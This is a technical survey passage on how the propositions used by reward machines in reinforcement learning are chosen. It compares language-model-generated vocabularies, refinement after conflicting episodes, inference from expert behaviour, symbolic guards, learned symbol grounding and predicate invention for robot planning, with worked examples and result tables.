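The prompts for the Python functions are unclear about whether a proposition marks an event or a lasting condition. The writing prompt describes a function that returns true if a condition holds in the current state, while the test in the review prompt is whether the condition "becomes true". The functions read only the current state, so they match the writing prompt. For example, `lost_y_key` is true from the start of every episode, before the agent has held the yellow key. This causes no trouble because the reward machine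 reads it only after the agent has picked up the key.

### What people had to correct

A person could take the critic's place in any round and give advice in plain English. Creus Castanyer and colleagues list where this happened:

| Environment | Problem | Human advice or change |
|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | none; a person confirmed the machine after three rounds | none |
| BlockedUnlockPickup | none | none |
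| Craftium | none | none |
| UnlockPickup | the machine ignored a key dropped after pickup | add a transition for losing progress |
| KeyCorridor | the reward was too sparse | define intermediate rewards, for example for crossing doors or entering new rooms |
| Meta-World | the robot grasped objects but did not move them to the goal | rescale some rewards and keep the events |

KeyCorridor is the clearest case of a wrong level of detail. Faced with competing demands for a small machine and a dense reward, the model had favoured the small machine. The person suggested what sort of event would count as progress but didn't write any propositions, and the two propositions about the purple doorway fit that suggestion. The person could tell that the first machine was too sparse, which neither the model nor the critic had noticed.

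The reward machine for UnlockPickup lacked a transition for losing the key. The machine already had to detect when the agent held the key, so it needed no new distinction, only a transition for when the agent no longer held it. The critic overlooked this omission even though its checklist covers missing edge cases and penalties for lost progress. In DoorKey, the models included the same transition without help.

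The name "UnlockPickup" may be a slip for UnlockToUnlock. The list of interventions omits UnlockToUnlock, although the experiments include it. Elsewhere, the paper gives UnlockPickup a transition for losing the yellow key with a penalty of 0.1, and the printed UnlockToUnlock machine has the same transition and penalty. If the two names refer to the same task, the human advice led to `lost_y_key` and probably to `lost_r_key`.

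In Meta-World, the robot had learned to collect the reward for grasping and stop there. Changing the reward amounts fixed this without changing the vocabulary. A poor training result is therefore weak evidence that the propositions are at the wrong level of detail. RM-VLM avoids this problem by not letting the model set milestone rewards. Its prompt fixes the reward at 0 for intermediate transitions and 1 for completion, and the program computes any reward shaping from the finished machine.

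The large set consisted of 1,000 grid tasks from XLand-MiniGrid, for which several open models wrote machines without human help. Another language model judged whether the machines and the Python functions were correct, and larger models generally did better. Some models were better at one than the other. Mistral-Small, for instance, wrote valid machines more reliably than correct functions. But these tasks come from a formal language that already has goals such as "the agent holds a" and "a and b are on neighbouring tiles". A model can turn such goals directly into propositions, so the scores are weak evidence of how well it chooses a level of detail when nobody has supplied one.

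### Testing RM-VLM's vocabularies

Parac and Ardon compared generated propositions with ones written by an expert. They used Gemma-4-31B on three environments with four tasks each, and repeated the process ten times. The expert's vocabulary has five propositions in every environment.

Generated propositions can differ from the expert's in name or factorisation, so to compare them, the researchers had the same model write each generated proposition as a Boolean formula over the expert's. In every run, the generated vocabulary could express all the expert propositions that the tasks required. If the translations are correct, the model therefore drew the distinctions the tasks needed.

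The language model often factorised the propositions differently from the expert. In GeoGrid, it wrote one proposition for each object instead of using the expert's propositions for colours and shapes. It generated 173 propositions in all. If each run produced one vocabulary per environment, the average was 5.8 propositions per vocabulary, slightly more than the expert's five.

All but one of the 173 propositions appeared in at least one machine the model later wrote. The model therefore seldom added propositions it had no use for, but it may not have used as few as possible. For example, in GeoGrid, a model with six object propositions will use all six to write the task of visiting every object, although three colours and one shape would be enough.

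The translation step may also hide differences in meaning. The expert's vocabulary for the robot arm has "the window is fully open" but no proposition for a closed window, so a half-open window and a closed one get the same label. If the model wrote "the window is closed", the closest formula would be "not fully open", and the study would treat the two as the same proposition even though they differ when the window is half open.

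Parac and Ardon next had the model write a machine for each task and compared it with the expert's. Two machines count as equivalent if the same shortest label sequences complete the task, up to a length of 15. For the one repeating task, the comparison covers a single cycle. They also tested two ways of asking for the machine. The decomposed prompt requests a separate small machine for each independent subgoal, which a program then combines, and the monolithic prompt requests one machine for the whole task. The table gives the number of equivalent machines:

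| Task | Expert's propositions, decomposed | Expert's propositions, monolithic | Generated propositions, decomposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeoGrid, all four tasks | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Robot arm: open the drawer and window | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Robot arm: close and lock both | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Robot arm: put the cube in the drawer | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
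| Robot arm: cube in the drawer, window open | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Pickup: three boxes in order | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Pickup: all six objects, in colour order | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Pickup: three balls in order, avoiding boxes | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Pickup: a ball, a box, another ball | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Total | 120 of 120 | 87 of 120 | 114 of 120 |

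The six failures with generated propositions were malformed machines, such as ones with two possible transitions for the same label. The vocabularies could express the tasks, but the model made more mistakes when it wrote machines over them, possibly because some of the hints about the environment use the expert's symbols. This can't be the whole explanation, since GeoGrid's hints use them too and its machines had no errors, while the robot arm's hints are in plain words.

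How the model was prompted mattered more than where the propositions came from. With the same expert vocabulary, the monolithic prompt failed on 33 of 120 runs, including all 30 on the three robot-arm tasks that can be completed in several orders. Suppose the machine for opening the drawer has three states (locked, unlocked and open) and four transitions, two forward and two back, and the machine for the window has the same structure. A single machine for both has nine states and 24 transitions, because each of the drawer's four transitions appears once for each of the window's three states, and vice versa. That count excludes steps on which both change. The decomposed prompt requires only eight transitions. The monolithic failures came from the size of the machine that the model had to write, though a designer who saw only those failures might blame the propositions.

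The tasks also left little room for choosing the wrong distinctions. They are explicit commands such as "pick up the red box, then the green box, then the blue box". The researchers also wrote a description of each environment that lists its objects, colours and shapes. For the robot arm, the description includes what open, closed, locked and unlocked look like. A request like "tidy the table" would have been a harder test of the model's judgement, because neither the command nor the scene description would settle which objects and conditions matter.

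### Expressing a task and learning it

For every training result reported in RM-VLM, Parac and Ardon used the expert's propositions, machines and assumptions about which labels are likely, rather than the generated propositions. The generation study therefore tests whether a language model can express the tasks, not whether an agent can learn from the model's vocabulary. ARM-FM's agents trained with generated propositions, but the experiments don't compare different vocabularies for the same task.

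The choice of vocabulary could matter even when two vocabularies express the same things. Object propositions like the ones Gemma wrote for GeoGrid lack the redundancy that helps expose labelling errors. In Parac and Ardon's example, with a detection rate of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05, a report of "red" and "circle" meant an 84% chance that the agent was on a red object.

Now suppose that the vocabulary has one proposition per object, with the same error rates, and the model reports only "red circle". The agent is on an empty cell 58 times as often as on the red circle, so the relative weights of the two main explanations are

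58 × 0.05 × 0.95⁵ ≈ 2.24 for an empty cell, and 0.9 × 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.70 for the red circle.

With the other five objects included, the chance that the agent is on a red object is only about 24%. An agent standing on the red circle gets a fully correct report about 70% of the time with either vocabulary, but that report is much weaker evidence with object propositions, because a single false alarm can produce it. The real labelling model makes far fewer errors on GeoGrid, so the difference there would be smaller. In a harder environment, the factorisation the language model happens to choose could affect how well the agent learns.

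The wording of a proposition could have a similar effect. The expert's proposition "the window is fully open" proved hard to label, and a language model might have chosen a wording that was easier or harder to label.

Parac and Ardon's rules also use language to build a state abstraction, since the vocabulary keeps what the commands mention and drops the rest. An agent that sees the whole grid loses nothing it needs. In MiniWorld-Pickup, the agent sees only what is in front of it, and the propositions record which objects it has picked up but not where it last saw the others. Even with perfect labels, agents succeeded in 58% to 93% of episodes, depending on the task. The policy receives only the last three frames and the estimated machine state, so it may lack the information it needs to find an object it saw earlier. The learning algorithm or the recorded episodes could equally be responsible.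 Adding a proposition such as "the red ball was last seen on the left" would help to identify the cause, but the prompt would exclude it because no command mentions where the ball was last seen.

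## Setting the granularity from data

A language model chooses propositions before any agent has tried the task. An agent's experience can then show that the propositions are too coarse, if two episodes have the same trace but different rewards. In 2020, Toro Icarte and colleagues wrote that nobody yet knew how to learn a reward machine and its labelling function together. Methods for this now exist, though mostly for small problems.

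### Refining after a conflict

One approach is to start with few propositions and add one whenever the stored episodes contradict each other. Suppose the task is again to visit both red objects in GeoGrid for a reward of 1, and the agent starts in the empty cell between them. The vocabulary starts empty, and the candidates are "red", "green", "blue", "circle" and "triangle". After each episode, the learner looks for the smallest machine that reproduces all the rewards so far:

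| Episode | The agent stands on | Final reward | The learner's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | empty, red triangle, empty, red circle | 1 | finds a four-state machine that counts steps and gives a reward on the fourth |
| 2 | empty, empty, empty, empty | 0 | finds the same trace as in episode 1, adds "red" and finds a two-state machine, such as one that rewards the second red label |
| 3 | empty, red circle, empty, red circle | 0 | finds the same trace as in episode 1, adds "circle" and finds a two-state machine, such as one that rewards the triangle followed by the circle |
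| 4 | empty, red circle, empty, red triangle | 1 | finds no earlier episode with this trace, keeps the vocabulary and finds a three-state machine, such as one that accepts either order |

Episodes 2 and 3 require new propositions because no machine could fit the old labels. Episode 4 only requires another machine state. (If episodes continued after the reward, the machine would need a fourth state to avoid paying twice.)

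A conflict shows that at least one pair of steps needs different labels, but it doesn't always show which pair. Episodes 1 and 3 differ only at their second step, so only "circle" or "triangle" can separate them. Episodes 1 and 2 differ at two steps, so any one of "red", "circle" or "triangle" would have separated them.

The final vocabulary is sufficient but finer than necessary. "Red" and "circle" produce four labels, but the task needs only three. A final check of the machine's transition table would show that the label for blue and green circles can share a group with the empty cells.

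If no candidate proposition separates two conflicting episodes, a person or a language model has to propose another. If the two episodes are identical in every recorded detail, no proposition can separate them, and the reward is either random or depends on something that wasn't recorded.

Model checking, the automatic verification of hardware and software, has long used a similar loop, which Clarke and colleagues introduced in 2000 as counterexample-guided abstraction refinement. The checker starts with a simplified model that merges many states of the real system. If it finds a path to an error, it tests whether the real system can follow that path. The error is real if the system can. If it can't, the path exists only because the model merged states that behave differently, so the checker splits them and starts again. Two episodes with the same trace and different rewards are likewise evidence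 of a bad merge. But a model checker can examine every path through its simplified model, while a learning agent has only the episodes it has collected, so it can miss a distinction until two of those episodes happen to conflict.

This kind of refinement never adds milestones, because a missing milestone doesn't cause a conflict. In DoorKey, `at_goal` is enough to predict the goal reward, so nothing prompts the learner to add the key or the door. Before the agent first reaches the goal, every reward is 0 and even `at_goal` seems unnecessary. The method therefore helps only an agent that already finds some rewards.

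### Learning from an expert's actions

An expert's actions can reveal distinctions without any reward data. In *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025) infer reward machines from an expert's behaviour when the labels are known. In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, they also infer the labels. This second method is given a model of the environment and the probability of each expert action in each state after each history.

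One task in the paper is a patrol on a 4 × 4 grid with four rooms, A, B, C and D, which the robot must visit in order. In a given cell of room B, the robot should go on to C if it has come from A, but to D if it has already been to C and is passing back through B. The paper uses the term "negative example" for two histories that lead to different behaviour in the same cell.

A solver then looks for labels and transitions that fit all the negative examples. For each cell k and proposition p, a true-or-false variable records whether p is the label of k. Another set of variables records whether p moves the machine from state i to state j. The solution must satisfy these constraints:

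- Each cell has exactly one proposition.
- Each combination of machine state and proposition leads to exactly one next state.
- The two histories in every negative example end in different machine states.

To express the last constraint, the method defines a matrix Mₖ for each cell, which gives the machine's next state when the robot enters that cell. For a history through cells k₁ to kₜ, the final machine state is

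v = Mₖₜ … Mₖ₂ Mₖ₁ e₁,

where e₁ represents the initial state. The solver must make v different for the two histories. The user can also require that repeated labels leave the machine state unchanged.

Since each cell has only one proposition, a grid with 16 cells never needs more than 16 propositions. But the method minimises the number of machine states, not propositions, so with a limit of five propositions in the patrol task, the solver could give one cell of room A its own label, with the same transitions as the rest of the room, and still satisfy every constraint. The limit is therefore also a granularity setting. A user who doesn't know the right number could try one proposition, then two, increasing the limit until a solution exists.

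At best, the method recovers the labels and transitions up to renaming, because the expert's behaviour contains no names. A separate procedure must then find rewards that explain the behaviour. For the patrol task, the solver returned 36 solutions. These are all the same solution, with the three non-initial machine states and three of the four propositions renamed in every possible way (6 × 6). The count suggests that the researchers allowed exactly four propositions.

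The theoretical guarantee requires histories of up to 16 × 4² = 256 cells for this grid and a four-state machine. In practice, nine were enough, but they produced an enormous number of negative examples. The researchers therefore developed a way to select histories. It samples some of the remaining solutions and looks for a pair of histories that half of them send to the same machine state and half to different ones. If the expert's actions show that the pair is a negative example, about half of the sampled solutions are wrong. These are the costs for the patrol task:

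| | All histories | Selected histories |
|---|---|---|
| Longest history | 9 | 13 |
| Negative examples | 414 million | 292,000 |
| Memory for negative examples | 24.76 GB | 0.147 GB |
| Average total time | 7,186 s | 3,545 s |

At the larger of two sample sizes, only the 36 correct solutions remained in 29 of 30 trials that used selected histories. When the researchers chose histories at random, an average of 378 solutions remained. The method also recovered the labels and machine for a second task, in which a robot carries items between two locations and avoids a danger zone.

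These results come from an idealised setting with 16 states and exact knowledge of the expert's action probabilities. If the probabilities were estimated from recordings, almost any two histories would seem to lead to slightly different behaviour, so the method would need a statistical test. The expert is also unusually informative because it maximises reward plus a bonus for random behaviour, which makes its probabilities reflect how much better one action is than another. An expert that always took the best action would reveal less.

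This method doesn't discover DoorKey's milestones either. The key and the door are visible in the grid, so the expert's actions depend only on the current state. There are no negative examples, and a one-state machine is enough.

### Guards instead of labels

In Krug and Neider's symbolic reward machines, formulas called guards replace labels. If the observation is a position (x, y), the guard for entering an office might be 5 ≤ x < 6 and 5 ≤ y < 6.

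Their learning method, LSRM, infers a new machine after each wrong prediction, as Xu and colleagues' procedure does. The user can list the possible guards or supply only a template. Krug and Neider's template is a box, which sets an interval for each component of the observation. A guard can also cover everything outside a box. A solver chooses the intervals and transitions together, using as few machine states as possible. A wrong prediction can therefore lead to a new machine state, a new boundary or both.

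The user no longer has to choose propositions, but the granularity depends on the form of the guards, the variables they can test and the number of guards each machine state may have. Boxes suit positions and speeds, but they would be a poor way to recognise a red circle in a camera image, because the circle's pixels vary with its position and the light.

The limit on the number of guards can also be restrictive. Suppose GeoGrid's red circle and red triangle are in the same row, with one empty cell between them. While the agent has visited neither, the machine should react to each object and stay in its initial state everywhere else. The two objects need one box each. The remaining cells form neither a box nor the outside of one, so they need two more guards, one for the cell in the middle and one for everything outside the three cells. A machine limited to three guards per state cannot have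 this initial state.

Krug and Neider prove that LSRM learns a machine with the right rewards in the limit if it observes every sequence of states infinitely often and the guards or templates can express the conditions in the true machine. The second condition requires the guard language, like a vocabulary of propositions, to be fine enough for the reward.

They tested the method on two tasks in a grid-based office, the same two tasks in an office with continuous positions, and a version of Mountain Car. In this version, the car had to climb the hill on the right, return to the valley and nearly stop, then climb the hill on the left.

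| Environment | Performance with learned machines | Learned machines |
|---|---|---|
| Office grid | optimal | correct rewards in every possible episode |
| Continuous office | good, not optimal | almost correct boxes in the template version |
| Mountain Car | good, not optimal | close enough for good performance |

In the continuous office, the edges of the learned boxes for one task were off by at most about 0.002. Agents given the correct machine also performed below optimal in the continuous environments, so inaccurate guards don't explain the whole gap. Q-learning without memory and a neural network that saw the last 100 observations both did much worse.

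When the random seeds were the same, agents that were given a symbolic machine performed exactly like agents with an ordinary reward machine and matching labels. Testing observations in the guards is convenient but gives the agent no more information than good labels would.

One of the office tasks also made the subgoals easy to find because it rewarded each stage. The robot had to visit two offices and return to its starting point, with rewards of 1, 2 and 10 along the way, and the machine had to account for each reward. With only a final reward, the method would have no direct evidence of the intermediate locations.

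### Learning what symbols mean

A neural network can also learn the labelling function. *Learning Symbolic Representations for Reinforcement Learning of Non-Markovian Behavior* (2023) is an earlier work on learning symbols for rewards that depend on the past. In Umili and colleagues' Neural Reward Machines, a function called the symbol grounding gives each environment state s a probability g(s, p) for each symbol p. If the machine is in state q, it moves to q′ with probability

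Σₚ g(s, p) · δ(q, p, q′),

where δ(q, p, q′) is the probability of that transition when the symbol is p. Because the whole calculation uses probabilities, training can adjust the grounding until the machine predicts the observed rewards.

Suppose two symbols, a and b, have the same transitions from every machine state. Their terms in the sum are then

[g(s, a) + g(s, b)] · δ(q, a, q′).

Only the total probability of a and b affects the prediction, so the rewards give no information about how to divide it between them. Gems and empty cells are such a pair in the pickaxe, door and lava task, so a trained model could label every gem as an empty cell and still make no wrong predictions.

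The rewards also fit any of the 3! = 6 ways to assign names to the pickaxe, door and lava. Gems and empty cells can each have either of the two remaining symbols, which gives 2² = 4 possibilities. So 24 assignments predict every reward correctly, but only one has the intended meaning.

Umili and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds these ambiguities for a given task. A designer could use it to decide which symbols need some correctly labeled examples. An agent that only ever performed the one task would not need them, but a later instruction to avoid lava would fail if the network had learned to label lava as a pickaxe. Learning from one task's reward therefore tends to preserve only the distinctions that task needs. Whoever writes the machine must also still choose the number of symbols.

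### Inventing predicates for planning

Research on robot planning has gone further in choosing the vocabulary itself. It uses predicates, which are propositions with places for objects, such as On(block1, block2). In *Predicate Invention for Bilevel Planning* (2022), Silver, Chitnis and colleagues start with the predicates that describe the goals and add others that make planning faster.

Their planner first uses the predicates to find an abstract plan, such as "pick up b2, then stack it on b3", and then searches for the continuous details, such as where to grip the block. If it can't find any that work, it moves on to the next abstract plan. Good predicates save time by ruling out abstract plans that are bound to fail.

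The candidates are the 200 simplest predicates that a small grammar can generate from thresholds on object features, "not" and "for all". The method repeatedly adds the predicate that most improves a score, and stops when none does. Actual planning time would be the ideal score, but measuring it for each set of predicates would require training several neural networks. Silver and colleagues estimate it from demonstrations instead. If an abstract plan and the demonstration differ in length by d actions, they estimate the plan's chance of working as

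(1 − ε) · εᵈ, with ε = 10⁻⁵.

A plan much shorter than the demonstration is suspect because a good demonstrator would probably have used it if it worked. The score combines each plan's chance of working with the size of the search, a penalty of 1,000 for each attempt to fill in a plan's details, and a penalty of 100,000 if no plan works.

The following example is based on one in the paper. The robot must stack b2 on b3 and b1 on b2, but b4 is in the way on top of b2. The demonstration takes six actions:

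| Predicates | Shortest abstract plan | Actions | Estimated chance of working |
|---|---|---|---|
| goal predicates only | stack b2, stack b1 | 2 | about 10⁻²⁰ |
| and "holding" | pick up and stack b2, then b1 | 4 | about 10⁻¹⁰ |
| and "nothing above" | pick up b4, then pick up and stack b2 and b1 | 5 | about 10⁻⁵ |
| and "hand empty" | put b4 aside, then pick up and stack b2 and b1 | 6 | about 1 |

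The first two additions barely change the chance that the shortest plan works. If the score depends only on that plan, it may improve too little for the search to make those additions. Silver and colleagues found that basing the score on more than one abstract plan can smooth it and make the search easier.

They compared the method with a score based on bisimulation, which measures how well the predicates predict the next abstract state. This score selected useful predicates but too few of them. In the block environment, it selected only "holding" and the goal predicates, probably because it counts errors only on demonstrated actions. A good demonstrator never tries to pick up a block from under another, so the demonstrations contain no evidence against a model that allows it.

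These are the percentages of new tasks that the planner solved within ten seconds, averaged over ten runs with 50 tasks each:

| Environment | Goal predicates only | Invented predicates | Handwritten predicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| placing blocks along a line | 39.6 | 98.6 | 98.4 |
| stacking blocks | 3.2 | 98.4 | 98.6 |
| washing, drying and painting objects | 0.0 | 100.0 | 99.6 |
| assembling parts with tools | 0.0 | 96.8 | 100.0 |

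In the first environment, the method recovered the two handwritten predicates and added two more, "this block is on no target" and "this target is clear". The planner could solve almost every task without the extra two, but they reduced average planning time from 0.045 to 0.006 seconds. A score based on planning time can therefore favor a more detailed vocabulary than the task strictly requires.

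### Newer candidates and scores

Later methods generate candidate predicates in other ways. *Bilevel Learning for Bilevel Planning* (2025) trains neural classifiers as predicates, then selects among them by hill climbing on a planning objective. *ExoPredicator* (2025) uses a vision-language model to propose concepts from a recorded episode and turns them into Python functions. It then selects the set that leads the planner to plans similar to successful demonstrations with the least computation. The vision-language model can propose more predicates than are useful because this selection removes the excess. ARM-FM and RM-VLM have no comparable selection step.

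*SkillWrapper* (2025) has a model compare contrasting pairs of transitions and name a predicate that explains the difference, such as "the gripper is empty" or "the plate is dirty". This resembles refinement after a conflict, except that the model can propose a new distinction instead of choosing from a fixed list. *Recover, Discover, Plan* (2026) learns predicates from robot failures, repeatedly adding the one that most improves a planning objective. A failed action can provide evidence long before the robot earns any reward for the whole task.

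In *What Makes a Good Symbol for Hybrid Discrete-Continuous Planning?*, Pan, Liu and Mao (2026) derive symbols from the planning algorithm. Their planner makes both discrete choices, such as which finger touches an object, and continuous ones, such as how hard to push. They call a set of symbols solver-sufficient if fixing the symbols' values makes the remaining problem easier without excluding the best solution.

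Pan and colleagues' method can test this exactly for systems whose dynamics are linear within each contact mode. It starts with a small set of symbols and checks whether an efficient linear program can solve what remains. If not, it first tries expressing the same symbols differently, since the difficulty may come only from how they are written. If that doesn't help, it turns one of the discrete variables causing the difficulty into a new symbol. They model this loop on counterexample-guided refinement, but their method refines the symbols when the remaining problem is too hard to solve, rather than when a prediction is wrong.

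On six simulated manipulation tasks, Pan and colleagues' planner succeeded in 88% to 100% of trials and ran 1.3 to 4.8 times as fast as a solver without symbols. Planners with predicates from two other methods, IVNTR and pix2pred, were slower than that solver on every task. CoCo, which predicts the discrete choices directly, was faster than Pan and colleagues' planner on three tasks but succeeded less often on all six.

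The number of symbols also depended on how far ahead the planner looked. In an obstacle-avoidance task, it rose from none at 4 steps to two at 16. In an object-alignment task, it rose from an average of four to eight. The useful level of detail can therefore change with the planner's settings, even when the environment and task stay the same.

### Could such a score choose propositions for a reward machine?

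The scores would not transfer unchanged, because planners and reinforcement-learning agents benefit from different propositions. "Hand empty" helps a planner rule out impossible plans but adds nothing for an agent that already sees its hand and receives no reward for emptying it. "Holding" could help both, since it also marks progress towards the goal.

Silver and colleagues also start with predicates that can express every goal. A method for reward machines would need to start the same way or check for episodes with the same trace but different rewards. It could then use a separate score to choose milestones.

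A candidate vocabulary can be scored by the time an agent needs to learn the task with it, but measuring this takes many training steps. Some of ARM-FM's experiments train for 10 million steps. At that length, testing 200 candidates would take 2 billion steps for a single round of the search. Learning time could be estimated with less computation by using demonstrations and the corridor calculation, in which exploration time grows with the square of the distance between milestones.

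Suppose a demonstration of DoorKey takes 20 steps. The agent picks up the key at step 6, comes near the door at step 10, opens it at step 13 and reaches the goal at step 20. Let the score be the sum of the squared distances between milestones plus 30 for each milestone:

| Milestones | Squared distances | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| none | 400 | 400 |
| near the door | 200 | 230 |
| key and door open | 134 | 194 |
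| key, near the door and door open | 110 | 200 |

The key and the open door together give the lowest score of any combination of milestones, but a search that adds one milestone at a time would miss this pair. It would start with "near the door", because this splits the episode in half, and end with all three milestones. If the penalty per milestone were below 24, all three would be the best choice.

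A single demonstration can't show whether a milestone is necessary. If the demonstrator happened to walk past a lamp, "near the lamp" could score as well as a real subgoal. Demonstrations that follow different routes would help rule out such coincidences. None of these planning papers tests such a score on reward machines, so its value for choosing milestones remains untested.
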